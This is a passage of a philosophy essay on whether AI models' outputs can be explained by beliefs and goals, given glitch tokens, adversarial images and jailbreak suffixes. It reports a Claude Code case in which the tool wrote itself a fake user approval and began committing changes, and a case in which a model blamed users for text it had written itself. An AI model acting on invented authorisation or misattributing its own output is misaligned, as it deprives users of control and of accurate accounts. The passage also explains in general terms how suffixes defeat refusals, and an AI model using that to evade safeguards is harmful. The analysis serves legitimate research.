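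Gibberish was less effective than readable text, however, when the goal was to make the model choose option A every time. Readable instructions on the theme of coming first made it choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for gibberish. In the three smaller models, the gap was 5 to 26 percentage points. Gibberish can apparently change the general way a model answers, but it is worse at conveying a specific instruction.

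*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes models given short strings that mixed characters from different scripts. The strings contained no clear request, and nobody had optimized them to produce a particular answer. The models' outputs identified the text as unreadable and often named a sensible response, such as asking for clarification. In the examples, the models then kept generating text instead, sometimes inventing a task or repeating one phrase until they reached the length limit. A model's statement that it can't read a string is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do next.

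### Which strings pass

In this table, a dash means that the studies give no clear result.

| String | Paraphrase | Reordering | Deletion | New tasks or captions | Restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues' garbled texts | – | – | Mostly passes | Passes for facts, partly for arithmetic | Passes, but selected for this |
| Melamed and colleagues' twins | – | Depends on the model | – | – | – |
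| Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts | Partly passes | Fails, as ordinary prompts do | Partly passes | – | – |
| Millière's made-up words | – | Passes for birds | – | Partly passes | – |
| DALL-E 2's bird phrase | – | – | – | Mostly passes | – |
| DALL-E 2's bug phrase | – | – | – | Mostly fails | – |

Duan and colleagues' texts most plausibly count as messages, because we can say that a model learned from one of them how many starfish Carly has, and use this to predict its answers to new questions. The twins probably mix a message with interference, since they contain recognizable parts of a request but also reproduce the wording of answers more closely than a paraphrase does.

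Even so, the suffixes that undo refusals seem to work by interference rather than as messages. The request already specifies what the answer should contain, so a suffix could only add something like "please comply". If suffixes worked that way, a plain instruction to cooperate should have much the same effect inside the model. But in the experiments on attention, suffixes dominated the information reaching the start of the reply far more than such instructions did.

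## Whose beliefs and goals: the assistant or the text predictor

People use "the model" both for the network that predicts text and for the helpful assistant that seems to answer them. This rarely causes confusion, because developers train the network to write what such an assistant would say. But a reply that makes no sense coming from an assistant may be what we would expect from a text predictor. Before concluding that beliefs and goals can't explain a reply, we should try both the assistant's and the text predictor's.

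### Messages that stopped too soon

Anthropic announced its model Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (Willison, 2026). By 27 July, people on the social network X were sharing its strange replies to very short messages. Some of these messages introduced text that didn't follow, and others contained only formatting that normally comes before more text. Opus 5 sometimes pointed out that something was missing, as a helpful assistant should. At other times it wrote stories, essays, dialogues, or messages that seemed to come from another user.

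The best measurements come from a blog post, Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5* (2026). The blogger had Claude itself run the tests, sending 649 requests through Amazon's cloud service and 720 directly to Anthropic, and had an OpenAI model check the analysis. Ten identical requests produced replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. Some replies began in the middle of a word, which suggested that hidden text from Anthropic's software was leaking out. But a fixed piece of leaked text couldn't explain the replies to messages that broke off inside a file header, because those replies began by extending the user's own last word, for example from "post" to "post_title".

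The rate depended on what other instructions the model received, and on whether it could reason in writing before it answered. These are the results for one kind of message, sent directly to Anthropic:

| Instructions | Reasoning | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| None | On | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | On | 1 of 12 |
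| A line saying that the model is chatting with a user | Both settings | 0 of 24 |

The blogger concluded that ordinary chatbots were safe from the problem, but other people produced it in Anthropic's chat app by sending messages that announced missing text. In the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), one user reported success about 70% of the time. Another failed more than 30 times in the app, then succeeded through the developer interface with both Opus 5 and a Fable model. A third compared several accounts and found that some never showed the behaviour, perhaps because Anthropic's servers handled them differently.

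In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) describes several hundred replies he collected and says the problem mostly affected Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. From 2 August he could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5, though it was still easier to trigger in Opus 4.8. A forum user also thought Anthropic had patched the app. Anthropic had made no public comment when Nicholls wrote, so both the fix and the cause were still guesswork.

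Some people feared they were seeing other users' private messages. Nicholls couldn't disprove this but thought it extremely unlikely. The supposed user messages were full of expressions Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing", and many of the ones he saw used details the app had saved about him. One reply was a rejection letter from a medical journal for a study he had never conducted.

### An odd assistant, an unfinished document or a mistaken speaker

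When people asked the assistant why it had written the bizarre text, it told them that they had written it themselves. The forum thread describes this answer as consistent, and Nicholls got it whenever he asked. If the assistant had simply been saying bizarre things, perhaps as a joke or a guess at what the user wanted, we would expect it to address the user and, if asked, to explain the joke or apologize for the guess. A lie could explain its answer, but nothing else suggests that it was lying.

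The network's replies picked up exactly where the message stopped and followed any hints of genre it contained, as they should if the network was continuing an unfinished document. Users who announced a story got a story, and those who announced a mathematical proof got a proof that was not very good. The blogger also cut off an ordinary sentence in the middle of a word, and in all 12 replies the model said that the message seemed incomplete. When the cut came inside a document's header, the model continued the document. A broken sentence in a chat looks like an accident, but a text predictor has been trained on many examples of how a partial document continues.

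This doesn't explain why the model later blamed the user. Chat software puts special markers around each message to show who wrote it. A text predictor that read those markers correctly should predict an assistant that recognizes its own earlier reply.

The model may instead have been confused about who was speaking. If it treated the user's message as unfinished, it would add to that message and later attribute the addition to the user. We would then also expect the opposite mistake, which Austin's Nerdy Things found in two runs. In one, the model invented a message about learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, broke off at "Am I", then reasoned about how to answer the message's sender and gave advice about the dough.

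Similar confusion had occurred without an unfinished document. In spring 2026, Edward James Young reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes wrote itself a message labelled as coming from a human and then acted on it. He and a colleague saw this with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while the tool was monitoring training runs on its own. In another user's example, the tool asked whether to save some changes, wrote "Yes, please commit", and began to do so. A text predictor might well write the user's likely answer, but acting on that answer requires mistaking it for a real one. When the user said he hadn't typed this, the tool agreed and dropped the instruction.

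Confusion about the speaker therefore fits the follow-up answers best, and it is compatible with the unfinished-document reading. If both are right, the network continues a message that it treats as the user's, and that message may contain a story. But the follow-up answers could also come from an understandable false belief. An assistant that finds a manic confession in the conversation might reasonably conclude that the user pasted it in, because assistants don't usually write such things. Researchers could test for this by placing the same confession, marked as the assistant's reply, after a complete and ordinary message. If the model still attributed it to the user, the confession's content would be enough to cause the mistake.

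### Claude's habits in other people's messages

A good predictor of what a user will write should sound like that user. Nicholls's brother remarked that the messages in Nicholls's name didn't sound like him, probably because the app had saved only summaries of his conversations. They sounded more like Claude. Opus 5 also wrote about some subjects unusually often. In 160 early replies the blogger collected, 8.75% of first lines contained "cartograph" (as in "The Cartographer's Confession"), surely far more than in ordinary writing. So the network was not behaving exactly as it would have before its training as an assistant.

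Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, had already found a similar mixture in other Claude models. When they gave Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the request as part of a computer file, as a model with only pretraining might, instead of writing a poem. But in another test, the assistant's preferences affected how the model completed the user's message. The user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would give it a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

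The researchers repeated the test with other tasks and swapped which task went with which side of the coin. The model still favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, so a general bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the result. The version with only pretraining usually gave each side about 50%. Clément Dumas suggests that Claude's persona was steering the text from outside its own turn. Alternatively, training may have made pleasant outcomes more probable in any text, whoever its supposed author is. Either would explain how Claude's habits could appear in a user's message.

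### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) made the idea of separating the assistant from the network widely known. It describes the network, together with the software that draws words from it, as a simulator, and the characters in its text as simulacra. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator has none of its own, so there is no true voice behind the characters.

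The simulator is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a part than an actor who knows his, and its text is compatible with many characters. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object answers each question consistently and ends by naming an object that fits. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start.

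We can write the idea as a sum over possible characters c:

P(next words) = Σ_c P(c | text so far) · P(next words | c, text so far).

Suppose, for illustration, that a message breaks off and the model assigns a 30% probability to an assistant replying and 70% to the writer carrying on. About seven in ten replies will then continue the message. Adding a line that mentions a chat with a user should raise the assistant's share, as the blogger's results suggest. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether networks represent characters separately internally.

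They also propose a way to tell invention from sincere error. A chatbot playing an honest character with outdated information will give much the same wrong answer each time, whereas one making things up will give very different answers. By this test, what Opus 5 wrote about its own nature was invention, because when Nicholls used the same opening twice, one reply said Claude was conscious and the other called it an empty room.

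Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had only been pretrained, and they warned that further training might blur the distinction between simulator and character. Marks and colleagues now argue that this training makes the Assistant the model's usual character and that the Assistant's traits explain most of what users see, but they are unsure whether those traits explain everything. At one extreme, the network might be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. They also consider a simple mechanism that switches between characters, and a story whose plot leads the Assistant to do things it never intended. The cat-poem result is evidence against the alien agent, since the network showed no sign of having its own goals without the chat format.

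### Does a change of subject help?

We can imagine a writer for whom almost any text would make sense. If Opus 5 writes a frantic message about a research paper, we can attribute it to an imaginary, exhausted researcher. This even helps us predict a little, since the next sentence will probably be frantic too. But the attribution stops applying when the user asks for another reply, and the researcher's supposed beliefs and goals don't explain why the model wrote as him rather than as someone else. If we can invent a new character for every reply, we can explain any reply this way.

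Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, survey what an AI's beliefs and desires might belong to. One candidate is the model as a whole, but its behaviour varies too much between conversations for one set of beliefs and desires to predict it. Another is the hardware, but a single conversation may move between data centres, and one processor may handle many conversations at once. They think a better candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, because information the network computes early on shapes what it writes later. In the Opus 5 case, however, a single conversation could contain both a sleepless researcher and an assistant who denied having written the researcher's lines.

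Beckmann and Butlin's other two candidates involve personas, which they define as stable profiles that we can recognize again and interpret as characters. The assistant fits this definition, but most of the characters in Nicholls's replies probably don't. Beckmann and Butlin also describe experiments that found, in open models, a direction of internal activity that separates the usual assistant from roles such as a ghost or a demon. Measuring activity along such a direction during the strange replies might show whether the assistant was still present, but outsiders can't do this with Opus 5 because Anthropic keeps its weights private.

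Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend attributing beliefs to characters but not to the network. They compare a chat to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Her friend can predict the queen's moves from the queen's desires. He can do at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going, and he can then also predict what she does when she stops playing to discuss the rules. There is therefore no need to attribute a separate mind to the queen. They argue that a chat has no equivalent of Roberta, because the network is at best predictable from the design or physical stance. That leaves the character as the thing whose beliefs and desires predict the conversation.

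The Opus 5 case supports Keeling and Street's view that there is no player behind the assistant character. When Roberta stops playing the queen, her own wishes explain why. When the assistant disappeared, the best explanation was that pretraining had shaped the network to continue documents, and it was no longer tracking whose turn it was. Saying that the network wanted to finish the document would add nothing to this. But the case also raises a difficulty for Keeling and Street, who prefer Roberta to the queen partly because she explains the interruptions. By that standard, they should prefer the design-level account of Opus 5 to the character. The character is still useful because it makes prediction much easier. Knowing that a network continues text hardly helps us guess what it will say about somebody's tax return, while thinking of a knowledgeable assistant helps a great deal.

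Attributing the strange replies to the text predictor instead of the assistant therefore replaces the intentional stance for those replies but keeps it for ordinary ones. This is more than an excuse if we can predict when the assistant will disappear. The blogger's results partly let us do so, since a single line about a chat with a user made the difference between most replies and none. But the replies in Anthropic's app show that the boundary is less clear-cut.

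Attributing the behavior to a text predictor instead of an assistant doesn't even partly explain the failures with glitch tokens. A text predictor should be able to copy a string just as an assistant should, yet GPT-J, which had no assistant training, also failed to repeat most glitch tokens. If ChatGPT misread " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", the misreading is equally puzzling whether we attribute it to an assistant, a text predictor or a character in a story.

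## Whether these failures are malfunctions

If a short circuit makes a chess computer print question marks instead of a move, nobody concludes that the computer never had the goal of checkmate. Dennett allowed for such cases in 1971, since the intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed. If glitch tokens, adversarial images and suffixes make models malfunction, the strange outputs may not count against explaining the models by beliefs and goals either.

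The intentional stance also assumes a good design, and Dennett listed failures of that assumption separately, as "design weaknesses and lapses". If a computer plays every endgame badly because its programmers neglected endgames, we can still say that it wants to win, but we should stop saying that it knows how to play an endgame. A malfunction such as a short circuit doesn't require us to revise what we attribute to the computer, because we can't infer from it how well the computer will play once someone fixes the wiring.

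### What the designers intended

On the simplest account, a thing malfunctions when it doesn't do what its designers intended. All three failures are malfunctions on this account, because developers want a model to handle every entry in its vocabulary, a classifier to label pandas correctly, and a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests whatever else the message contains. But designers can intend more than they manage to build. If a company intended its chatbot to be right about everything, every false answer would be a malfunction, and no false answer could be evidence against our claims about what the chatbot knows.

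Of these failures, glitch tokens are the most like ordinary manufacturing defects. When developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, some tokens can end up with little or no training. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, say that a thing dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or effectively than we can justifiably expect of things of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth, for example, fails to start the car more often than other motors of the same model. Similarly, most of a model's embeddings let it repeat the corresponding token, but a glitch token's embedding doesn't. The altered panda and the suffix don't reveal any part that works worse than others of its type.

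### What training selected

*In Defense of Proper Functions*, by the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), defines functions by history instead. On her account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helps explain why there are hearts today. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, so it can fail at it. She adds that if a device normally does its job by producing items of a certain kind, those items inherit the job, even when abnormal conditions cause the device to produce one that can't do it.

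Developers keep using the same training procedure because it has produced models that predict text well, which it does partly by giving each token a usable embedding. The procedure can't do this for an under-trained token without text that contains it. The token's embedding still has the function of representing the token, but it is malformed.

A leftover fragment such as " practition" is a less clear case. The byte-pair program created it as a step toward " practitioner", and after that it had almost no use. Millikan notes in *Biofunctions* (2002) that it would be confusing to say a vestigial trait has a function it can no longer serve. A model's inability to repeat " practition" may be more like a person's inability to wiggle her ears than like a malfunction such as heart disease.

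When an adversarial image fools a network, no part of the network is malformed. Millikan allows that things can also fail "through no abnormality of their own", because the conditions that helped their predecessors succeed are missing. A bee may dance correctly and still send nobody to the nectar if the hive has no other workers. A classifier became sensitive to faint patterns because they went with the correct labels in its training photographs. When someone adds a gibbon pattern to a photograph of a panda, that condition is missing, so the network still detects the pattern but gives the wrong label.

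Functions can extend beyond the conditions that produced them, so the altered panda does not fall outside the network's function merely because nobody trained it on such pictures. Millikan discusses fruit flies that developed thicker skins after many generations in high heat. She agrees with the philosopher Elliott Sober that the function of these skins is insulation, because they would protect the flies from cold in the same way. A classifier's function similarly covers new photographs, which it labels correctly for the same reasons as the old ones. It is less clear that the function covers the altered panda, because those reasons no longer hold there.

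Suffixes also interfere with conditions a trained ability depends on. Training made the model likely to refuse when information about a dangerous request reaches the parts that strengthen the refusal direction. If a suffix crowds out the request, those parts are intact but receive too little information, like a smoke detector covered by a plastic bag. The model learned to refuse in the kinds of messages used in training, but not in every message a user could write.

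### What a part contributes to the system

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function as something the part can do that a correct analysis cites to help explain an ability of the larger system. The function is relative to that analysis, so it can change with the ability being explained. The heart functions as a pump when we explain how blood carries oxygen around the body. If we wanted to explain the sounds the circulatory system makes, we could describe the heart as a noise-maker, though Cummins thought such an analysis would be of little interest.

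Cummins defined functions without appealing to designers' intentions, partly because the intended and actual functions of complex computers may differ. This suits neural networks, since nobody chose their individual weights. But on his definition, a part can't have a function that it is unable to perform. The embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" doesn't help the model repeat text, so it lacks the function that most other embeddings have, and we can't say that it is malfunctioning. Millikan compares systems analysed in this way to the water cycle, in which clouds have the function of making rain but nothing counts as a malfunction.

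The same part can contribute to both a model's successes and its failures. Units that respond to faint patterns help a classifier label ordinary photographs, but also help explain how someone can fool it. Attention sinks help a model write fluently and apparently help adversarial suffixes work. Cummins's account gives no reason to call one contribution the part's real purpose and the other a breakdown.

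Cummins's account helps explain how these failures happen, but it doesn't excuse them as malfunctions. Millikan points out that any analysis of a washing machine assumes a fairly level floor, the right voltage, and clothes that aren't soaked in wet tar. The machine doesn't determine these limits, so whoever analyses it has to choose them. We could likewise exclude adversarial suffixes from the analysis of a chatbot, but a chatbot is supposed to accept whatever people type. Excluding " SolidGoldMagikarp" would be stranger still, since the developers' own program put it in the vocabulary.

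### The objection that nothing broke

Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them, every copy will add correctly, so the fault lies in the design, not in any copy. Likewise, every copy of a classifier's weights will label the altered panda "gibbon". The network computes exactly the function that its training produced, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that standard training doesn't require it to resist adversarial changes.

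de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument gives engineers too much control. Software is now too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault, and creating and running it involves many people and other programs. It can therefore perform badly without either a hardware failure or a design error. Neural networks seem an extreme case, because their developers don't write the weights at all.

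A more basic reply is that "function" is a normative term, which means it sets a standard that a thing may fail to meet. A diseased heart does exactly what its damaged tissue makes it do, but it doesn't do what hearts are for. Neander (1991) argues that biology needs a normative notion of function, and Millikan adds that a term can be normative without expressing a judgement of good or bad. The fact that a network followed its weights therefore doesn't show that it did what it was supposed to do. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's history can set the standard. Paul Sheldon Davies argues that historical accounts of function make malfunction impossible, and Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, thinks those accounts need adjusting to answer him.

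Calling a failure a malfunction requires a standard beyond our disappointment with the result. We can judge a glitch token against the thousands of working embeddings in the same model. For the altered panda image, the standard comes mainly from what people want the classifier to do. The case for calling that error a malfunction would be stronger if developers had trained the classifier to resist small changes and one still caused it to misclassify the image.

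Floridi and colleagues also propose a test for flaws that affect a whole product line. They count such a flaw as a malfunction if comparable products avoid it without extraordinary effort. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor malfunctions, because comparable ovens don't do this. A petrol car that pollutes doesn't malfunction as long as comparable cars also pollute or avoid it only with extraordinary effort. They apply the test to unwanted side effects, but we can also apply it to wrong answers.

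By this test, glitch tokens are more like the scorched floor, since GPT-NeoX had far fewer of them than OLMo, which used the same tokenizer. Adversarial images are more like pollution. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) argues that training can produce unstable networks even where stable ones exist, and the robust classifiers developers have trained are usually less accurate on normal photographs. Suffixes fall in between, since Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked most of the attacks that had worked, with little loss of the models' general knowledge.

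Dennett's excuse therefore fits glitch tokens best. Adversarial images and suffixes look more like design weaknesses, so they are a reason to be more modest about the beliefs and goals we attribute to models. For example, we might still say that a chatbot aims to refuse dangerous requests, but not that it will refuse them whatever else a message contains.

### From goals to design, but not to physics

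Dennett wrote that only the physical stance lets us predict malfunctions. The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). Someone who notices that an alarm clock is running slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. If it loses five minutes an hour and she sets it at 11 p.m. to ring at 7 a.m., its hands will take 8 × 60/55 hours to reach 7, so it will ring at about 7:44.

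Researchers successfully explained the three anomalies by how often a token appeared in the training text, which faint patterns went with which labels, and how attention divides its weight among the parts of a prompt. These explanations also don't depend on physical details such as the voltages in a chip. Rumbelow and Watkins came closest to physics when they suggested that tiny rounding errors made some answers vary, but that explanation is still about how computers do arithmetic.

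Dennett said that we take the intentional stance when we play against a machine, the design stance when we redesign it and the physical stance when we repair it. Tang and colleagues took the design stance when they fixed glitch tokens by giving the model the same text as different tokens. A physical repair, such as replacing the computer's chips, would not have fixed the problem.

Both sides of the argument about whether anything broke can be partly right, because we can describe a design at several levels. If we treat the embeddings as the model's parts, one of them doesn't do its job, but every part works if we treat the individual multiplications and additions as the parts instead.

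Some of these explanations sound a little like talk about beliefs. In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri imagine a smart speaker that plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna" when its owner asks for Rihanna's "Umbrella". He might say that the speaker believed he wanted Dylan, or that one of its modules turned his speech into the wrong text. Larghi and Datteri think the second explanation differs from the design stance because it mentions internal representations that are about something.

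The same is true when researchers say that part of a model's activity signals harm. Dennett accepted such language as a loan of intelligence. A theorist who calls something inside a system a signal or message must eventually explain how the system reads it, without assuming a little reader inside. Researchers have partly done this for refusals by tracing how attention heads strengthen the refusal direction.

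### Failures that an opponent can cause at will

A short circuit happens by chance, but someone with a working suffix can use it again. Dennett's chess player took the intentional stance only because she had no better way to predict the computer's moves. If she knew a series of keystrokes that always made the computer give up its queen, she wouldn't need to think about its goals.

People also have weaknesses that others can exploit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that camouflage and disguises can deceive people. A burglar who drugs a night watchman can probably do it again the next night, but we don't conclude that the watchman never wanted to protect the building. The drug prevents him from acting on what he knows and wants, and on other nights he behaves like someone guarding a building. Both reasons for excusing him still apply when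 somebody causes the failure deliberately.

It matters how easily someone can cause such a failure. If any stranger could put a watchman to sleep by saying a nonsense word, his wish to guard the building would be a poor guide to how he would behave around strangers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows Dennett in attributing beliefs where doing so helps predict behavior, but warns that this can be much harder with language models than with people or animals. One reason is that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and every message a user sends to a chatbot changes its context.

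As with failures of performance, the excuse needs evidence of interference besides the failure itself. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for such evidence by measuring how much the request contributes before the model writes a word. Users of a private model can't measure this, so they will often have only the failure as evidence.

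## Whether these failures are noise around a real pattern

Useful descriptions often have exceptions, so we don't always need to explain a failure away. People say that a train leaves at nine although it sometimes leaves late. Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that beliefs are real in roughly this way. They belong to a pattern in behaviour that lets us predict much of what people do, and the pattern can be real without fitting every case. He illustrated the idea with pictures made of black and white dots, and gave a test that lets us work out how many exceptions a pattern can have.

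### Black bars with some dots wrong

Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots in each row, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. It also changed some dots at random, from 1% of them in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst. Dennett expected readers to see the squares even with a quarter of the dots wrong. At 50% no pattern remains, because the colour of a dot no longer depends on its position.

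To decide when a pattern is real, he imagined sending a picture to someone else. The sender could list every dot, which takes one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per dot, or 900 bits in total. Or she could describe the bars and then list the exceptions. A pattern is real if some such description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The test borrows from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description shorter than the series itself.

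If a share p of n dots are exceptions, scattered at random, an efficient code can record them in about n · H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For Dennett's pictures this gives:

| Dots changed | Bits to record the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

The sender must also describe the bars, so for the worst picture this method takes slightly longer than listing the dots.

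### Ten thousand answers

We can apply the same test to a chatbot. Suppose somebody asks it 10,000 yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, such as whether 7 × 43 is more than 300, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. She then wants to tell a friend, who already has the questions, what the chatbot answered. She could send a list of 10,000 bits, or she could send the rule "It knows arithmetic and answers honestly" and a list of the exceptions.

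If 1% of the answers break the rule, there are 100 exceptions. Recording the position of each one takes about 13.3 bits, or 1,330 bits for all 100. Because their order doesn't matter, a better code takes only 10,000 × H(0.01), or about 808 bits. With 10% exceptions, it takes about 4,690 bits. The rule has 40 characters, which take 320 bits at eight bits each. The whole description comes to about 1,130 bits with 1% exceptions and 5,010 with 10%, compared with 10,000 for listing the answers without a rule.

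The pattern is still real when failures are rare, and even when they are fairly common. A person describing the model's answers states the rule only once, so it saves more writing as the number of answers grows.

The rule is short partly because the friend already knows arithmetic. Relying on that knowledge is fair, since the friend can also use it to predict calculators and schoolchildren. Dennett considers an unfair shortcut, in which the sender gives each picture a letter and transmits only the letter. He answers that a system of names would have to cover every possible picture, which would make the names as long as the lists of dots.

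A low rate of exceptions doesn't always show that a rule is a good one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and a chatbot refuses 99 of those and helps with everything else. The rule "It helps with everybody's requests" has fewer than 1% exceptions, but recording them takes about 800 bits. The rule "It refuses dangerous requests and helps with the rest" has one exception, which takes about 13 bits to record. An explanation in terms of goals has to give a shorter description than simpler rules do, as well as a shorter one than a full list of the chatbot's responses.

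### Two people betting on the same data

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but fails only about 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that Brown has to work much harder, and that he is getting rich with the simple pattern. If both allow for their errors when they choose their odds, both will make money, and there may be no basis for calling one right and the other wrong.

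Suppose Jones's rule takes 200 bits and has 10% exceptions, while Brown's takes 3,000 bits and has 5%. For 10,000 yes-or-no answers, Jones's full description takes 4,890 bits (200 for the rule and 4,690 for the exceptions), and Brown's takes 5,864 (3,000 and 2,864). For 100,000 answers, Jones's takes about 47,100 bits and Brown's about 31,600. Brown's is shorter than Jones's beyond about 15,300 answers, but at both sizes both descriptions are far shorter than a bare list of the answers.

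Engineers also accept some error for simplicity when they use Newton's mechanics for most calculations, although Einstein's is more accurate. According to Dennett, the choice may depend on how quickly we can recognize the simple pattern, how much calculation we can do and how dangerous errors are.

Describing a chatbot by its beliefs and goals is like using Jones's pattern. It is easy, but it fails for some glitch tokens and adversarial inputs. It is harder to tell whether those failures are noise than it is in the example of the dots.

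### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Jones and Brown bet on whatever comes next, which neither of them controls, but anyone who uses a chatbot controls its input. Suppose Jones wins $1 whenever his rule holds and loses $50 whenever it fails. If the rule fails 1% of the time, he gains $49 per hundred bets on average. If Brown can choose cases where the same rule fails half the time, Jones loses $2,450 per hundred bets on average.

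An error rate therefore means little until we know which inputs it covers. The models in Tang and colleagues' table failed to repeat 7% to 9% of the tokens in their vocabularies, but people presumably rarely type most of those tokens, so ordinary conversations should contain far fewer failures. Almost all possible strings of ten tokens are gibberish, so if we counted every string equally, beliefs and goals would predict very little of the models' behavior.

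Attackers can change the rate without changing the model. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rule about refusing dangerous requests and helping with the rest in 1% of ordinary requests and 60% of attackers' requests. For 10,000 requests, the record of exceptions grows as follows:

| Requests from attackers | Exceptions | Bits to record them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 808 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1,178 |
| 20% | 12.8% | 5,519 |
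| 50% | 30.5% | 8,873 |

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, makes a similar criticism of Dennett's test in general. If one cause produces a pattern in some data and other causes produce the noise around it, replacing only the causes of the noise can make a different pattern give the shortest description. He concludes that compression doesn't reliably pick out the patterns that correspond to something in the world, because the result depends on noise unrelated to the pattern.

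It would be odd if a chatbot lost its goals on any day when attackers outnumbered customers, since the mix of users doesn't change how it responds to each request. We can therefore describe the two groups separately. With 5,000 requests from each, the exceptions take about 404 bits for the ordinary users and 4,855 for the attackers. The total is 5,259 bits, plus the bits needed to identify which requests are attacks, compared with 8,873 when the groups are described together. The pattern among ordinary requests is as clear as it was without the attackers.

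Dennett's discussion of the Game of Life supports this reply. The game runs on a grid of cells that are on or off, and a single rule uses the number of a cell's eight neighbours that are on to set its next state. Some groups of cells, called gliders, seem to travel across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy any glider that runs into them. Predictions about gliders hold only if nothing gets in the way. A player who knows the game can wreck a glider every time by putting an eater in its path, but gliders are still a real pattern and far easier to follow than individual cells.

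The reply works only if we can say what counts as getting in the way before we see whether the prediction fails. We can often do this with a suffix, because a request that ends in gibberish looks unusual before the model answers. But we can't do it by eye when an altered photograph looks normal. If we say only that the classifier recognizes animals "except when someone has fooled it", our explanation again lacks power in Lederman and Mahowald's sense.

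### Exceptions that have a pattern of their own

Dennett's program spoiled the dots at random. Neural networks fail much less randomly, since the same adversarial image often fools several networks and researchers can find many glitch tokens by examining a model's weights.

We can calculate how much such knowledge shortens a description of the failures. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a measurement of its weights picks out 200 tokens that include 90 of the failures. Recording which of the 200 fail takes about 199 bits, and recording the other ten failures among the remaining 9,800 tokens takes about 114. The total is 313 bits, compared with 808 without the measurement. For someone who already has the weights, the measurement therefore describes a second real pattern if the measurement itself can be explained in fewer than about 495 bits. The explanation could be longer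 if the measurement also worked for other models.

This doesn't make the first pattern less real. By "noise" Dennett means whatever a description leaves out, and Brown makes his money from a pattern in what Jones treats as noise. We can use the measurement to predict which tokens will cause trouble, but not what the model will say about the causes of the First World War.

McAllister uses the height of the sea's surface to show that one set of measurements can contain several patterns. The surface is about 20 kilometres farther from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. Tides, winds and currents cause smaller differences. Someone studying the effect of rotation can treat the other differences as noise, although each has its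 own cause.

A real pattern also doesn't need a tidy mechanism behind it. Dennett made a second set of pictures by scattering black dots more thickly around five positions, then repeatedly picking three neighbouring dots and giving all three the majority's colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step in the process drew a bar. *True Believers* makes the same distinction about people, as *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains. We can be confident that people's behaviour shows a pattern of beliefs while doubting that a matching pattern in their brains produces it. Likewise, tracing a model's glitches to causes in its weights tells us about the mechanism but doesn't remove the pattern in the model's ordinary answers.

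Images are a harder case because the faint patterns that mislead classifiers also help them label normal photographs correctly. A description of those patterns would cover both the successes and the failures, so it might replace "it recognizes animals" rather than add to it. According to McAllister, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross count a pattern as real only if no other real pattern makes the same predictions more efficiently. If they are right, "it recognizes animals" might not describe a real pattern.

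For now, nobody can state the faint patterns briefly. The fullest description available is the network's full set of weights, which is much longer than "it labels the animal in the picture." Dennett makes a similar point against the philosopher Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. Dennett argues that a description of every neuron would explain more of the noise but might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use.

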